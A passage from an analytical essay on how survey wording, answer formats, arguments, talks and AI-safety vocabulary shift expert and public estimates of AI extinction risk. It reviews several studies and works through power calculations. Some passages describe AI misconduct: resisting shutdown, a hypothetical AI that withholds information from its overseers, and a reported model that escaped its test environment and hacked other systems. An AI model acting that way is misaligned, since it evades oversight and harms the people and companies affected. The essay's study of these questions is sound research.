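A cleaner comparison in the same survey kept the definition fixed and changed only the answer format. Half the researchers received dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years away, and estimated the probability that machines would reach the milestone by each date. The other half received probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% and estimated the number of years until the chance reached each level. The chance of high-level machine intelligence reached 50% at 34 years in the first group's answers and at 17 years in the second group's.

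Nobody knows whether forecasts are more accurate when a survey supplies dates and asks for probabilities or when it supplies probabilities and asks for dates. Grace and colleagues weighted the two formats equally, so they can compare one survey with the next as long as the formats and weights stay the same. If one survey supplied only dates and the next supplied only probabilities, the predicted date of human-level AI could be 17 years earlier in the second survey even if nobody had changed their mind.

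At least one change of wording made little difference. AI Impacts gave some researchers a definition of "AI safety research" that included work on bias and fairness as an example, and gave others the same definition without that example. The two groups had similar views on how much society should prioritize the field.

### A share of votes is not a probability

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute set up LEAP, a panel that includes more than 300 experts who regularly make forecasts about AI. One of its first questions described slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and does years of research in days or weeks. The panelists predicted what percentage of the panel would say, in December 2030, that each scenario came closest to what had happened.

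The Institute initially reported the average answers as if they were the probabilities of the scenarios, with 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow progress. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that a share of the votes is not a probability. For example, a forecaster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win the election.

Suppose Ana thinks there is a 23% chance of progress so fast that the whole panel votes for "rapid", and a 77% chance that nobody does. On average, she expects "rapid" to get 23% of the votes. Ben is sure the evidence will be mixed and exactly 23% of the panel will vote for "rapid". If asked what share of the panel will vote for "rapid", both can answer 23%, although Ana thinks "rapid" has a 23% chance of winning and Ben thinks it has no chance. Ana could also reasonably answer 0%, because she thinks that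 is the most likely share.

In November 2025, the Institute corrected its report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario. The number stayed the same, but the new wording makes clear that it is not the experts' probability of rapid progress. The question was about the speed of progress, not catastrophe, but readers could make the same mistake with a question about how many experts will come to regard AI as an existential threat.

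### What researchers mention without a prompt

All of these questions name an event and ask people to judge it. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) object that AI Impacts treated researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and that asking for the probability of extinction leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. Their team at University College London surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers in the summer of 2024 and asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" 3,718 researchers answered in their own words.

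O'Donovan and colleagues sorted the answers into categories by hand, allowing up to three for each answer. Malicious use was the most common at 10.6% of answers, followed by misuse at 9.9%, misinformation at 8.8% and the impact on jobs at 7.1%. Only 3.4% fell under existential risk. They call this result a corrective to the focus on long-term, speculative risks.

The existential risk figure depends partly on how the team defined its categories. The team counted existential risk separately from "alignment and control", which accounted for another 4.0% and covers whether AI follows human values and stays under human control. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* (Karanam), the team's main coder acknowledges that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story" for this reason. Some people in the second group may fear extinction, while others may only be thinking of an unreliable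 system that makes decisions about loans. Together, the two categories account for at most 7.4%, since one answer could count towards both.

This result can be consistent with the AI Impacts survey, in which between 38% and 51% of researchers, depending on the question, gave extinction or a similarly bad outcome a probability of at least 10%. A person's greatest worry may not be extinction, even if they think it has a substantial probability. If 100 researchers all thought there was a 10% chance that AI causes extinction, but all worried most about misinformation because they see it every day, O'Donovan and colleagues would correctly record no one with existential risk as their main worry, and AI Impacts would correctly record a median of 10%.

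The AI Impacts survey contains evidence for this explanation. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers how much concern each of eleven worrying scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information came first, with 86% choosing "substantial" or "extreme" concern. These researchers came from the same sample that gave extinction a median probability of 5% or 10%, and they also put a more familiar problem first when asked about concern.

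The open question can understate how seriously people take extinction, because it misses people whose second-greatest worry is extinction. A direct question can overstate it, because people who had never considered the subject have to give a number and settle on something like 5%. The two surveys also reached different people at different times, and only 15% of those AI Impacts contacted and under 8% of those the London team contacted took part. The gap between 3% and 38% therefore doesn't measure the effect of the question format.

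Karanam suggests that the language of existential risk has caught on, partly because the 3% was about the same in universities and companies. But a single survey can't show that this language has spread, and the team may have classified an answer as existential risk even if the respondent never used the term.

### How large a label effect would have to be

In a randomized experiment where everybody answers in the same format, the effect of a name only has to stand out from chance. How many people this takes depends on how much their answers vary. The standard deviation in the AI Impacts question about future AI advances was 23 points, which is large because a few researchers gave very high probabilities. For a test with the usual 5% threshold for significance and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the number of people needed in each of two groups is roughly

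n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 23² / d²,

where d is the size of the effect in percentage points. An effect of 3 points, about what the mention of lost control produced, requires around 920 people in each group. An effect of 1 point, the figure in the invented four-group example, requires around 8,300. That is about three times as many people in each group as answered the whole AI Impacts survey.

A term's effect would have to be much larger to show up in a comparison of surveys with different questions. The means for AI Impacts' three extinction questions ranged from 14.4% to 19.4%, even though all three went to the same kind of people in the same survey. A 2-point difference between a survey that used a term and one that didn't could easily come from the rest of the question's wording. If one survey collected percentages and the other collected odds, the difference in format can change estimates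 by a factor of nearly a million, which would hide the effect of a term even if it doubled everyone's estimate.

The answer format also affects how large the effect of a name looks. A name that raises estimates from 13% to 14% makes them about 8% higher in relative terms. The same relative increase turns odds of 1 in 100 million into about 1 in 93 million, a difference of practically zero percentage points. An experimenter who found no effect in the odds version might conclude that the name did nothing, even though it had changed people's estimates in the same proportion.

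## How far do headlines, arguments and debates move a stated probability?

The sample sizes in those calculations depend on how much we expect a name to change people's estimates. Some researchers have asked people how likely an AI catastrophe is before and after they read an argument, heard a talk or spent months in debate. These studies changed the content along with the words, so they can't isolate the effect of a label, but they help estimate how large it could be. If reading a whole argument moves the average estimate by one or two percentage points, a ten-point shift from adding a two-word name to that argument would be surprising.

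This isn't a strict limit, because an off-putting name could cancel part of an argument's effect.

### A single argument

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four polls from 2024 that tested short arguments on about 570 Americans, 500 of them in the main poll. Participants first said how likely very advanced AI, if humanity develops it, is to cause extinction or substantially disempower humanity. They then read one of eleven texts, rated from 1 to 5 how compelling it was, and answered the first question again. Ten texts argued that AI is dangerous. The eleventh, a control, was introduced like the others as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but argued only that AI might contribute substantially to music production.

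In the main poll of 500 people, about 100 (20%) raised their estimate, 75 (15%) lowered it and the other 65% didn't change it. If those who changed their answer had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in 15, so the poll is fairly weak evidence that the arguments raised people's estimates at all. For the ten real arguments, the average estimate rose by about 1.3%, presumably meaning percentage points. Asking the same question twice within a few minutes may have hidden some of the effect, because people like to appear consistent.

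The music text ranked third from the bottom at raising estimates, ahead of two real arguments, but third from the top at seeming compelling, ahead of eight. With about 45 readers per text, chance could easily have changed the order. Still, the result resembles the "Depathapy" experiments. Readers saw a sentence announcing a threat, with nothing to back it up. They found the text about as compelling as a real argument, but relatively few raised their estimates. One participant in the polls rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their estimate from 26% to 0%.

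In the first poll, each argument came with a list of counterarguments. Seven people raised their estimate, 21 lowered it and 12 left it unchanged. Those who lowered it often said they had found the argument fairly compelling. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments in two later polls, estimates rose overall. The polls were small and used different people, but the reversal suggests that counterarguments can affect estimates more than the arguments themselves. A reader of the results called this embarrassing and proposed adding a reply to each counterargument, to see whether the effect would reverse again or nearly disappear.

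The argument from expert opinion was the weakest of the ten. According to the same reader, the claim was that experts put "substantial credence (e.g. 5%)" on human extinction. Participants began with an average estimate of 24% and a median of 11%, so for many of them 5% was a reason to lower their estimate. The most effective arguments were about ordinary human processes getting out of control, such as people using AI to make catastrophic tools. Arguments about dangerous new agents, including the treacherous turn, were less effective.

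The answer format mattered here too, though far less than the choice between percentages and odds did in the Forecasting Research Institute's test. Some participants typed a number, some moved a slider and some pressed a button for a range. Slider users changed their answers more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to hit the same spot twice. Such accidental changes inflate the number of people who seem to have changed their minds, but they should roughly cancel out in the average. Button users gave much lower estimates before they had read anything. Two of the buttons were "less than 1%" and "1–5%", which may have made low answers seem more acceptable.

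Suppose a name adds half as much to people's estimates as an argument did in the main poll, or 0.65 points. By the formula in the previous section, an experiment would need nearly 20,000 people in each group to detect the difference reliably. Asking each person for an estimate before and after reading the text would reduce this number, because the experimenter could subtract the first estimate from the second.

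### Five headlines

The largest experiments on the subject are in Hoes and Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), which tested whether talk of extinction makes people care less about harms that AI already causes, such as bias and misinformation. In 2024 they ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, and they registered their hypotheses in advance. The first experiment had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

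In each experiment, one group read five headlines with opening paragraphs about AI as an existential threat, a second read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in topic but not in quality or sensationalism.

Hoes and Gilardi asked three kinds of question. "Capability" was how likely participants thought AI was to cause a problem or be capable of causing it. "Likelihood" was how likely they thought the outcome was within ten years, and "impact" was how significant they thought it would be if it happened. The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed the average answers. The p-values are adjusted because the study tested 69 hypotheses. If all of them were false, three or four would be expected to pass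 the usual 5% threshold by chance without the adjustment.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| Capability, existential risks | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Capability, existential risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability, immediate harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| Capability, immediate harms | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
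| Capability, immediate harms | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood, immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood, immediate harms | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact, immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact, immediate harms | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause an existential catastrophe by about 6% or 7% of the full range of the five-point scale. On the ten-point scale, the change was only about 3% of the range and was not significant after the adjustment. Hoes and Gilardi had set out to test whether the headlines made people less concerned about immediate harms, and they found no consistent sign of this.

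These changes can't be converted into percentage points of p(doom), because someone can think that AI is capable of causing extinction and also think that it almost certainly won't. Hoes and Gilardi came to suspect that their capability question mixed up likelihood with impact, so they added the separate questions in the second experiment. The article's main text gives no estimate of how the headlines changed the likelihood rating for existential risks, the measure closest to credence. It does report that people in the third experiment rated existential risks as less likely than immediate harms.

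The control group also makes it hard to isolate the effect of the headlines' content. Its members read no headlines, so some of the difference could come from having just read any five news items about AI. The immediate-harm headlines would be a better baseline.

The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) takes the result as evidence against the idea that individuals are easily distracted, but notes that funders and regulators still might be. It also suggests that describing AI in human terms may make speculative agents more vivid, and says researchers still need to find out whether this has an effect of its own. "Treacherous turn" describes AI in human terms, since treachery requires an intention to deceive. Hoes and Gilardi's comparison can't isolate the effect of such a word, because the group that didn't read the headlines also missed the rest of the story.

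### An hour with a speaker

A talk gives people more time with the arguments. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about AI catastrophe. He spoke for about 13 minutes, then Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, put counterarguments to him in a conversation of about 35 minutes. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes or so.

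Kestin and Soares (2026) report the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. One of them spoke at the event and the other moderated it. They asked the audience for the probability that AI causes human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, assuming AI companies carry on largely unimpeded. About 180 people attended, and they could match the before and after answers of 89.

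The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people gave a higher answer than before, 6 gave a lower one and 54 gave the same one. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this exaggerates the change, because people chose from seven ranges and Kestin and Soares counted each range as its midpoint. Someone who moved from 59% to 61% would have switched from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range and been counted as a 20-point rise.

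The people who had heard least about the subject moved most:

| Earlier exposure to the arguments | People | Went up | Went down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

(The remaining person had heard nothing.) The simplest explanation is that the newcomers were hearing the arguments for the first time, while the others had already taken them into account. Estimates before the talk were not significantly related to earlier exposure, so the well-read didn't have less room to go up. This also counts slightly against the view that the vocabulary inflates belief, because people who had read a great deal about AI risk had presumably met plenty of its terms, yet their estimates before the talk weren't noticeably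 higher than those of people who had read a little. But everyone in the room had chosen to attend a talk with "Everyone Dies" in the title, so the newcomers were hardly typical of people new to the subject.

Kestin and Soares asked about earlier exposure only after the event, which allows another explanation. A woman who heard many unfamiliar arguments and doubled her estimate might also conclude that she had known less beforehand than she thought. If so, the change in her estimate would have influenced how much earlier exposure she reported, and therefore which row of the table she was in.

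The study has no control group, so some people might have raised their estimates simply because they had spent an hour thinking about AI, or because they had just listened to a speaker who clearly wanted them to. Kestin and Soares acknowledge the social pressure but note that the poll was anonymous. They also acknowledge that their ten self-described experts, two of whom lowered their estimates, are too few to support a conclusion.

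The rise after an hour of talk was about five times as large as the rise after a short argument in the AI Impacts poll. The audiences, questions and answer formats all differed, so this doesn't show that talks are five times as persuasive.

### Months of debate

If the effect of exposure kept accumulating, people who spent months with the arguments should change their estimates a lot. The Forecasting Research Institute tested something like this in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports 170 participants, about half of them superforecasters and half specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear war and disease. They first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate groups of superforecasters and specialists. Later the organisers merged each group of superforecasters with a group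 of specialists and asked everyone to forecast again.

The organisers encouraged people to take the debate seriously by paying cash to those whose teammates voted their comments and explanations the most useful. The institute's research director describes this in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024).

The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years. These were the median estimates for AI by 2100:

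| | Catastrophe | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 12% | 3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% |

Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, conclude that neither side materially moved the other in four months. They find this puzzling if participants were carefully weighing evidence, but less so if they were looking to confirm what they already thought, which is harder to expose when nobody will know the answer for decades.

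Some participants blamed the set-up. In the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, one said that feedback often took more than a week to arrive, and by then they had forgotten the details. Another said they had never had a conversation in a comment thread that changed both people's minds, and would have liked calls. A third wondered whether strong team identities had made both sides stubborn. Drop-outs may also have affected the results. A commenter cited drop-out rates of 19% for superforecasters and 51% for experts. If the experts who left differed from those who stayed, their leaving could have changed the median or hidden a change caused by persuasion.

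*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the follow-up by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, dealt with several of these complaints. The project brought together eleven people who were sceptical of AI risk and eleven who were concerned about it in April and May 2023. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project.

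This time the sceptics read a series of essays on why this century could be decisive for humanity, as well as other material on AI risk. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and each had to summarise the other's view. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical concerned participant 31.

| Chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Start | End |
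|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Sceptics, mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned, mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The sceptics' median rose while their mean fell, so it isn't clear that they became more worried as a group. Five raised their forecasts because of a real change of view and four lowered them. In the other group, six people lowered their forecasts and nobody raised them, but the debate seems to have had little to do with it. GPT-4 had just come out, and three of the six said that governments and the public were responding to AI risk better than they had expected. One of the three cut their forecast from 60% to 30% partly for this reason. Only one of the six gave a reason that sounds like an ordinary argument: a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans appeared. Without a control group that skipped the debate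 during the same two months, nobody can separate its effect from that of the news.

Rosenberg and colleagues don't think misunderstanding explains the continued disagreement, because participants could summarise the opposing arguments well. In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Karger says he sees no evidence that 1,000 hours would have produced agreement where 50 to 100 hours did not.

These results are some evidence against the idea that the vocabulary itself has a large effect. The sceptics spent about two working weeks reading and talking to people who had thought about AI risk for years, and they must have met many of the terms along with the arguments. Their median estimate rose only from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 830. If a name made a scenario much more believable to anyone who heard it, the estimate would probably have risen more. But Rosenberg and colleagues chose these eleven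 sceptics because they had already thought about AI risk and put extinction below 1%, so a name that had no effect on them could still sway people who have never considered the question.

Changing the question narrowed the gap between the sceptics and the concerned group much more than two months of debate did. At the end of the project, the two groups' medians on the original question, which covered the period up to 2100, still differed by a factor of more than 150. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked instead about the next thousand years and a broader set of outcomes, including a large fall in population or very low human well-being, the medians were 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned group. Much of the difference between a low p(doom) and a high one may therefore come from the deadline and the definition of doom, rather than from different views of AI.

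The sceptics generally distrusted long theoretical arguments but said they would respond to demonstrations. They gave about a 1% chance that independent evaluators would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Karger says that if this happened, the sceptics' estimate of an existential catastrophe would rise from 0.1% to about 1%. That would be a tenfold increase, compared with a 20% increase in their median during the debate.

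### What campaigns measure

Campaigners also test messages, but usually to find out what will make people act. The Seismic Foundation and its partners say openly in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) that they want to mobilise the public in favour of AI regulation. They surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025 about 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

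The method is called maximum difference scaling. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four of the messages, chosen at random, and picked the most and least compelling. A message scores well if people pick it as most compelling much more often than as least compelling. Unlike ordinary ratings, this method prevents a generous respondent from giving every message full marks.

On average, messages about jobs came first, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk came last. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that talk of extinction does not engage the public. They suggest several psychological explanations, which the survey didn't test, including that people avoid thinking about death and find it hard to care about dangers unlike anything they have experienced.

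It didn't measure credence either. As with the London team's open question, people can think extinction fairly likely and still put jobs first. The method also only ranks messages against each other, so one of the six themes would finish last even if all six would make people protest. And each theme had only three messages, so a single message could change its average a lot. One message, about an AI therapist that made somebody doubt what was real, greatly lowered the mental health average. Without it, the average was zero, meaning that people picked the theme's other two messages as best and worst about equally often.

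Trippenbach and colleagues also varied the approach of the messages, for instance by describing a risk, appealing to consensus or telling a story, and report that the theme mattered more than the approach. This is only indirect evidence about names, because a story and an appeal to consensus differ in the information they contain as well as in their wording.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports two rounds of dial tests, in which focus group members turn a dial to register their reactions as they listen to a script. The research company ran the tests in July and August 2026, with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In July, participants heard that they should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned about them.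 Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. AI Impacts' argument from expert opinion had also performed poorly, although the 5% figure is another possible explanation for that result.

Between the rounds, the full story came out of how an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and hacked others, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Engagious replaced the three executives in the August script with this incident. Most participants hadn't heard of it, many were horrified, and talk of catastrophic risks no longer struck them as fearmongering. Engagious calls the persuasive effect "sizable".

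That is roughly what the sceptical forecasters had predicted about themselves: a demonstration moved people whom warnings had not. If this is right, an AI scenario may also start to feel real because something like it happens, without any reification. But Engagious gives no sample size or scores, and it changed other parts of the script at the same time. It replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that AI is dehumanising, and it acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction. People in the August groups then brought up *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*, so familiar films may have helped them picture the danger, much as people in Carroll's experiment imagined an election victory. The summary doesn't name a client, but it describes the results as a compelling case for "safety guardrails" and dismisses the opposing script as full of weak arguments.

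### Which of these studies could detect a label effect?

| Study | Random assignment | Outcome | Result | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | One of eleven texts each, method not stated | Probability | +1.3 points | One short text |
| Hoes and Gilardi | Yes | Ratings of capability, likelihood and impact | +0.25 to +0.28 out of 5 for existential capability | Five headlines |
| Kestin and Soares | No | Probability, in ranges | +6 points | About an hour |
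| Karger and colleagues | No | Probability | Neither side moved materially | Four months |
| Rosenberg and colleagues | No | Probability | Medians 0.10% to 0.12% and 25% to 20% | Eight weeks |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | Random sets of four messages | Most and least compelling message | Existential risk last of six themes | One survey |
| Engagious | None reported | Dial reactions and discussion | No figures | One focus group |

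None of these studies could have detected a label effect, because none gave two groups the same text with and without a name. Hoes and Gilardi would have needed the smallest change, which was to add a group that read the existential-risk headlines with a plain description in place of a term such as "superintelligence", and to ask everyone for a percentage. If the 4,800 people in their third experiment were evenly divided, each group had about 1,200 members. By the earlier formula, that is enough to detect an effect of 3 points but far too few to detect an effect of 1 point. AI Impacts has short names for its arguments, such as "second species", and could randomly show or hide them, but with 45 readers per argument it could detect only a very large effect.

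All the results in the table come from the session itself or the end of the project, so they don't show whether a change lasted. The Harvard audience might have gone back to its old estimates within a week. A name might also have no immediate effect but help people remember the scenario when asked about AI months later. The only delayed test of a name described so far is the Russian team's one-week experiment with "Depathapy", which was too small to settle much even about that word.

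Small effects could also add up. Ten arguments that each raised someone's estimate by 1.3 points would raise it by 13 points if none of the effect wore off. The Harvard results suggest that later exposures have less effect than earlier ones, and the forecasters' estimates hardly changed over months. But neither project followed newcomers for several years in a community that uses the terms every day.

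## Are people who know the vocabulary more worried?

People who spend years in a community that uses these terms learn many of them, so researchers can look for a long-run effect of the vocabulary by comparing people who know the terms with people who don't. Field surveyed 111 AI experts and found that those who knew terms from AI safety were somewhat less likely to dismiss the risk. But nobody assigned the experts to learn the terms, so this doesn't show that the terms had any effect.

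### Who answered and what they knew

Field emailed 1,090 people and estimates that 10% responded. Most of those contacted had written papers for NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, and about 100 were PhD students in machine learning. Most of the AI safety researchers in the sample came from a fellowship in Cambridge, where Field ran the survey as a fellow. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, a sixth worked in industry and fewer than a tenth worked on AI safety.

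Respondents rated how well they knew four terms from AI safety and four from ordinary machine learning. "Instrumental convergence" is the tendency of agents with very different goals to pursue the same intermediate goals. An AI told to make money and one told to cure a disease would both fail if switched off, so both would have a reason to prevent it. "Scalable oversight" covers methods for checking and controlling AI systems as they become more capable than people. "Coherent extrapolated volition", a term from a 2004 paper by Yudkowsky, is a proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if people were wiser and better informed and had more time to think.

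| Term | Never heard of it or only heard of it | Know it fairly well or well |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | 33% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | 58% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 77% | 8% |

Everyone else knew the term a little. The "AI alignment problem" in the top row is the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests.

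The abstract of Field's paper reports that only 21% of experts had "heard of" instrumental convergence, but the results give 21% as the share who knew it well or fairly well. At least 37% must have heard of it, because that many knew it at least a little. The true figure is probably higher, since some of the other 63% had heard of it too, but the paper doesn't report how many.

### How strong is the link?

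Respondents also rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 to 5. The better they knew instrumental convergence, the less they tended to agree that "catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated". The correlation was −0.23, where 0 means no linear relationship and −1 means a perfect negative one. Squaring it gives 0.053, so familiarity with the term accounts for about 5% of the variation in the answers.

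For a sample of 111 people, the correlation's approximate 95% confidence interval is −0.40 to −0.05. The sample was probably smaller, because the correlations and p-values in Field's appendix fit about 82 people, which would widen the interval to −0.43 to −0.01. The true correlation could therefore be moderate or practically zero, so Field's conclusion that unfamiliarity "strongly correlated" with lower concern is too strong.

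The link also depended on the question. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at only 0.09 with agreeing that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Since 77% of experts agreed with that statement, there was less variation for familiarity to explain.

The gap was larger for the statement that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". Among people who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed, compared with 41% of the others. But that group was only about 26 people (23% of 111), so the 15% represents about four of them. People who knew the term had probably also read arguments about why a capable AI might resist being switched off, and any influence from those arguments would be a content effect.

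None of the nine statements called for a probability. Whether people call a risk overstated depends partly on whose claims they have in mind. An expert who puts the risk at 20% might call it overstated after reading Yampolskiy's 99%, while one who puts it at 2% might not after hearing colleagues dismiss it altogether.

### Ignorance, reification or selection

Field suggests that some experts are sceptical because they don't know the AI safety literature, rather than because they disagree with its premises. If that's right, explaining the arguments to them would make more of them worry. Field adds that public debate often presents cartoonish versions of the concerns, such as *Terminator*, and that the technical literature is discussed less often, even among AI experts.

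A critic such as Turner could interpret the same correlation differently. Learning the term "instrumental convergence" may lead people to treat a speculative tendency as an established property of intelligent machines, in which case the sceptics are the people the vocabulary hasn't misled.

Selection can happen without either effect. Suppose 300 of 1,000 people are worried about AI. Worried people read more about it, so 60% of them learn a certain term, compared with 10% of everyone else. Nobody changes their mind because of the term or anything they read along with it.

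| | Know the term | Don't know it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried | 180 | 120 | 300 |
| Not worried | 70 | 630 | 700 |
| Total | 250 | 750 | 1,000 |

Of the 250 people who know the term, 180 (72%) are worried, compared with 120 (16%) of the 750 who don't. A survey would show that people who know the term are four and a half times as likely to be worried, even though the label effect and the content effect are both zero.

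The correlation in this example is 0.53, more than twice the one Field found, so much weaker selection would be enough to explain Field's result. If 40% of worried people and 18.5% of the others learned the term, the correlation would be about 0.23. Worried people would only have to be about twice as likely as others to learn it, which seems plausible because the term comes up mostly in writing about the dangers of AI.

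The safety researchers alone could account for most of the correlation. Field's averages for them are all consistent with seven respondents. Their average agreement that the risks are overstated was 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics. Suppose the seven averaged 3.5 on a familiarity scale from 0 to 4 and everybody else averaged 1.2, with a standard deviation of 1.2 within each group. These familiarity figures are invented, but they fit the table above fairly well. Even if knowing the term were unrelated to concern within either group, the correlation across all 82 people would be about −0.19. Field reports average beliefs for each profession but not separate correlations, so readers can't check whether the link holds among people who don't work on safety.

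Two other results in the survey make reification less convincing as the main explanation. Familiarity with "scalable oversight" had a correlation of −0.21 with calling the risks overstated, almost the same as familiarity with "instrumental convergence". If ominous names caused the concern, the link should be weaker for "scalable oversight", which names a remedy and, if anything, sounds reassuring. Experts who know either term have probably read some of the same literature.

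The other result involves Markov random fields, a type of statistical model that has nothing to do with AI safety. The better respondents knew these models, the more they agreed that AI able to outdo the best human scientists is "too far away to be worth worrying about". This correlation was 0.28, slightly larger than the one between knowing instrumental convergence and agreeing with the "overstated" statement. The phrase "Markov random field" probably doesn't make anyone complacent. People who know it may have trained in a different part of the field or at a different time, and the same could be true of people who know "instrumental convergence". The appendix reports many correlations, though, so a few of this size could have occurred by chance.

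Field also found that 51% of the experts agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AI. This claim is close to what instrumental convergence predicts, yet 63% had never heard of the term or had only heard of it. If both percentages describe the same people, at least 14% of the experts accepted the idea without being familiar with the term.

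### Four texts assigned at random

The survey also included an experiment that could in principle separate selection from persuasion. Each expert read one of four texts, chosen at random, and rated the nine statements before and after reading it. One text, by Stuart Russell, the co-author of a leading AI textbook, summarised the fear that AI systems will not do what people want. An excerpt from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* told a vivid story about the near future. Bill Joy's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* warned mostly about technologies other than AI. A *Wired* article about preventing the malicious use of AI served as the control because it mentioned neither human-level AI nor existential risk.

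The experts became slightly more concerned after reading the texts, but Field found that neither this shift nor the difference between the texts was significant. The experts rated Russell's text the most convincing. Some objections were about evidence, and one reader compared a text's extrapolations to assuming that transistors will keep shrinking beyond what physics allows.

Field takes the small changes as support for the view that experts hold firm and distinct worldviews, but the experiment was too small to show this. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 per text if the software divided them evenly. If answers were as spread out as they were before the reading, comparing the final ratings of two groups that size would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 1 point on the five-point scale. Comparing each person's change would be more sensitive, but probably not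 enough to detect the quarter of a point by which Hoes and Gilardi's headlines raised ratings of AI's capability for existential harm.

A larger study would still have measured the effect of content, since the texts differed in their arguments, authors and tone. To isolate the effect of the technical terms themselves, it would have needed a second version of one text that replaced them with plain descriptions.

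### The arguments in plain words

Vael Gates, who talks to researchers about AI alignment, came closer to testing such a plain version. In February and March 2022, before ChatGPT came out, Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. According to *Interviews*, the project's website, Gates chose 92 of them at random from people who had submitted papers to two large machine learning conferences, and others recommended the remaining five. The low response rate made the sample less representative. Gates later recalled that usually fewer than 5% of the conference authors had responded, and suspected that those who did were unusually sociable, keen to help or interested in the payment.

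Gates described two arguments, mostly in ordinary language, and asked the researchers what they thought of them. *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*, Gates's own account of the patterns in the answers, gives the wording. The first argument was that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The second, roughly instrumental convergence without the name, was that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being shut off or limited in pursuing their goals, and that this is also dangerous.

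Gates asked researchers to imagine an AI running a company. The AI notices that its plans fail whenever people shut it down, and it needs their approval, so it leaves inconvenient information out of a one-page memo. Gates sometimes used the jargon "instrumental incentive" when explaining this, but the researchers also heard what the phrase meant.

The researchers were divided on both arguments. Of the 97, 55 called the first argument valid at some point in the conversation, and 55 called the second valid. These figures overstate agreement, because Gates's team counted anyone who ever called an argument valid, even if they also called it invalid. Fifty-eight people called the first argument invalid at some point, so at least 16 must have called it both.

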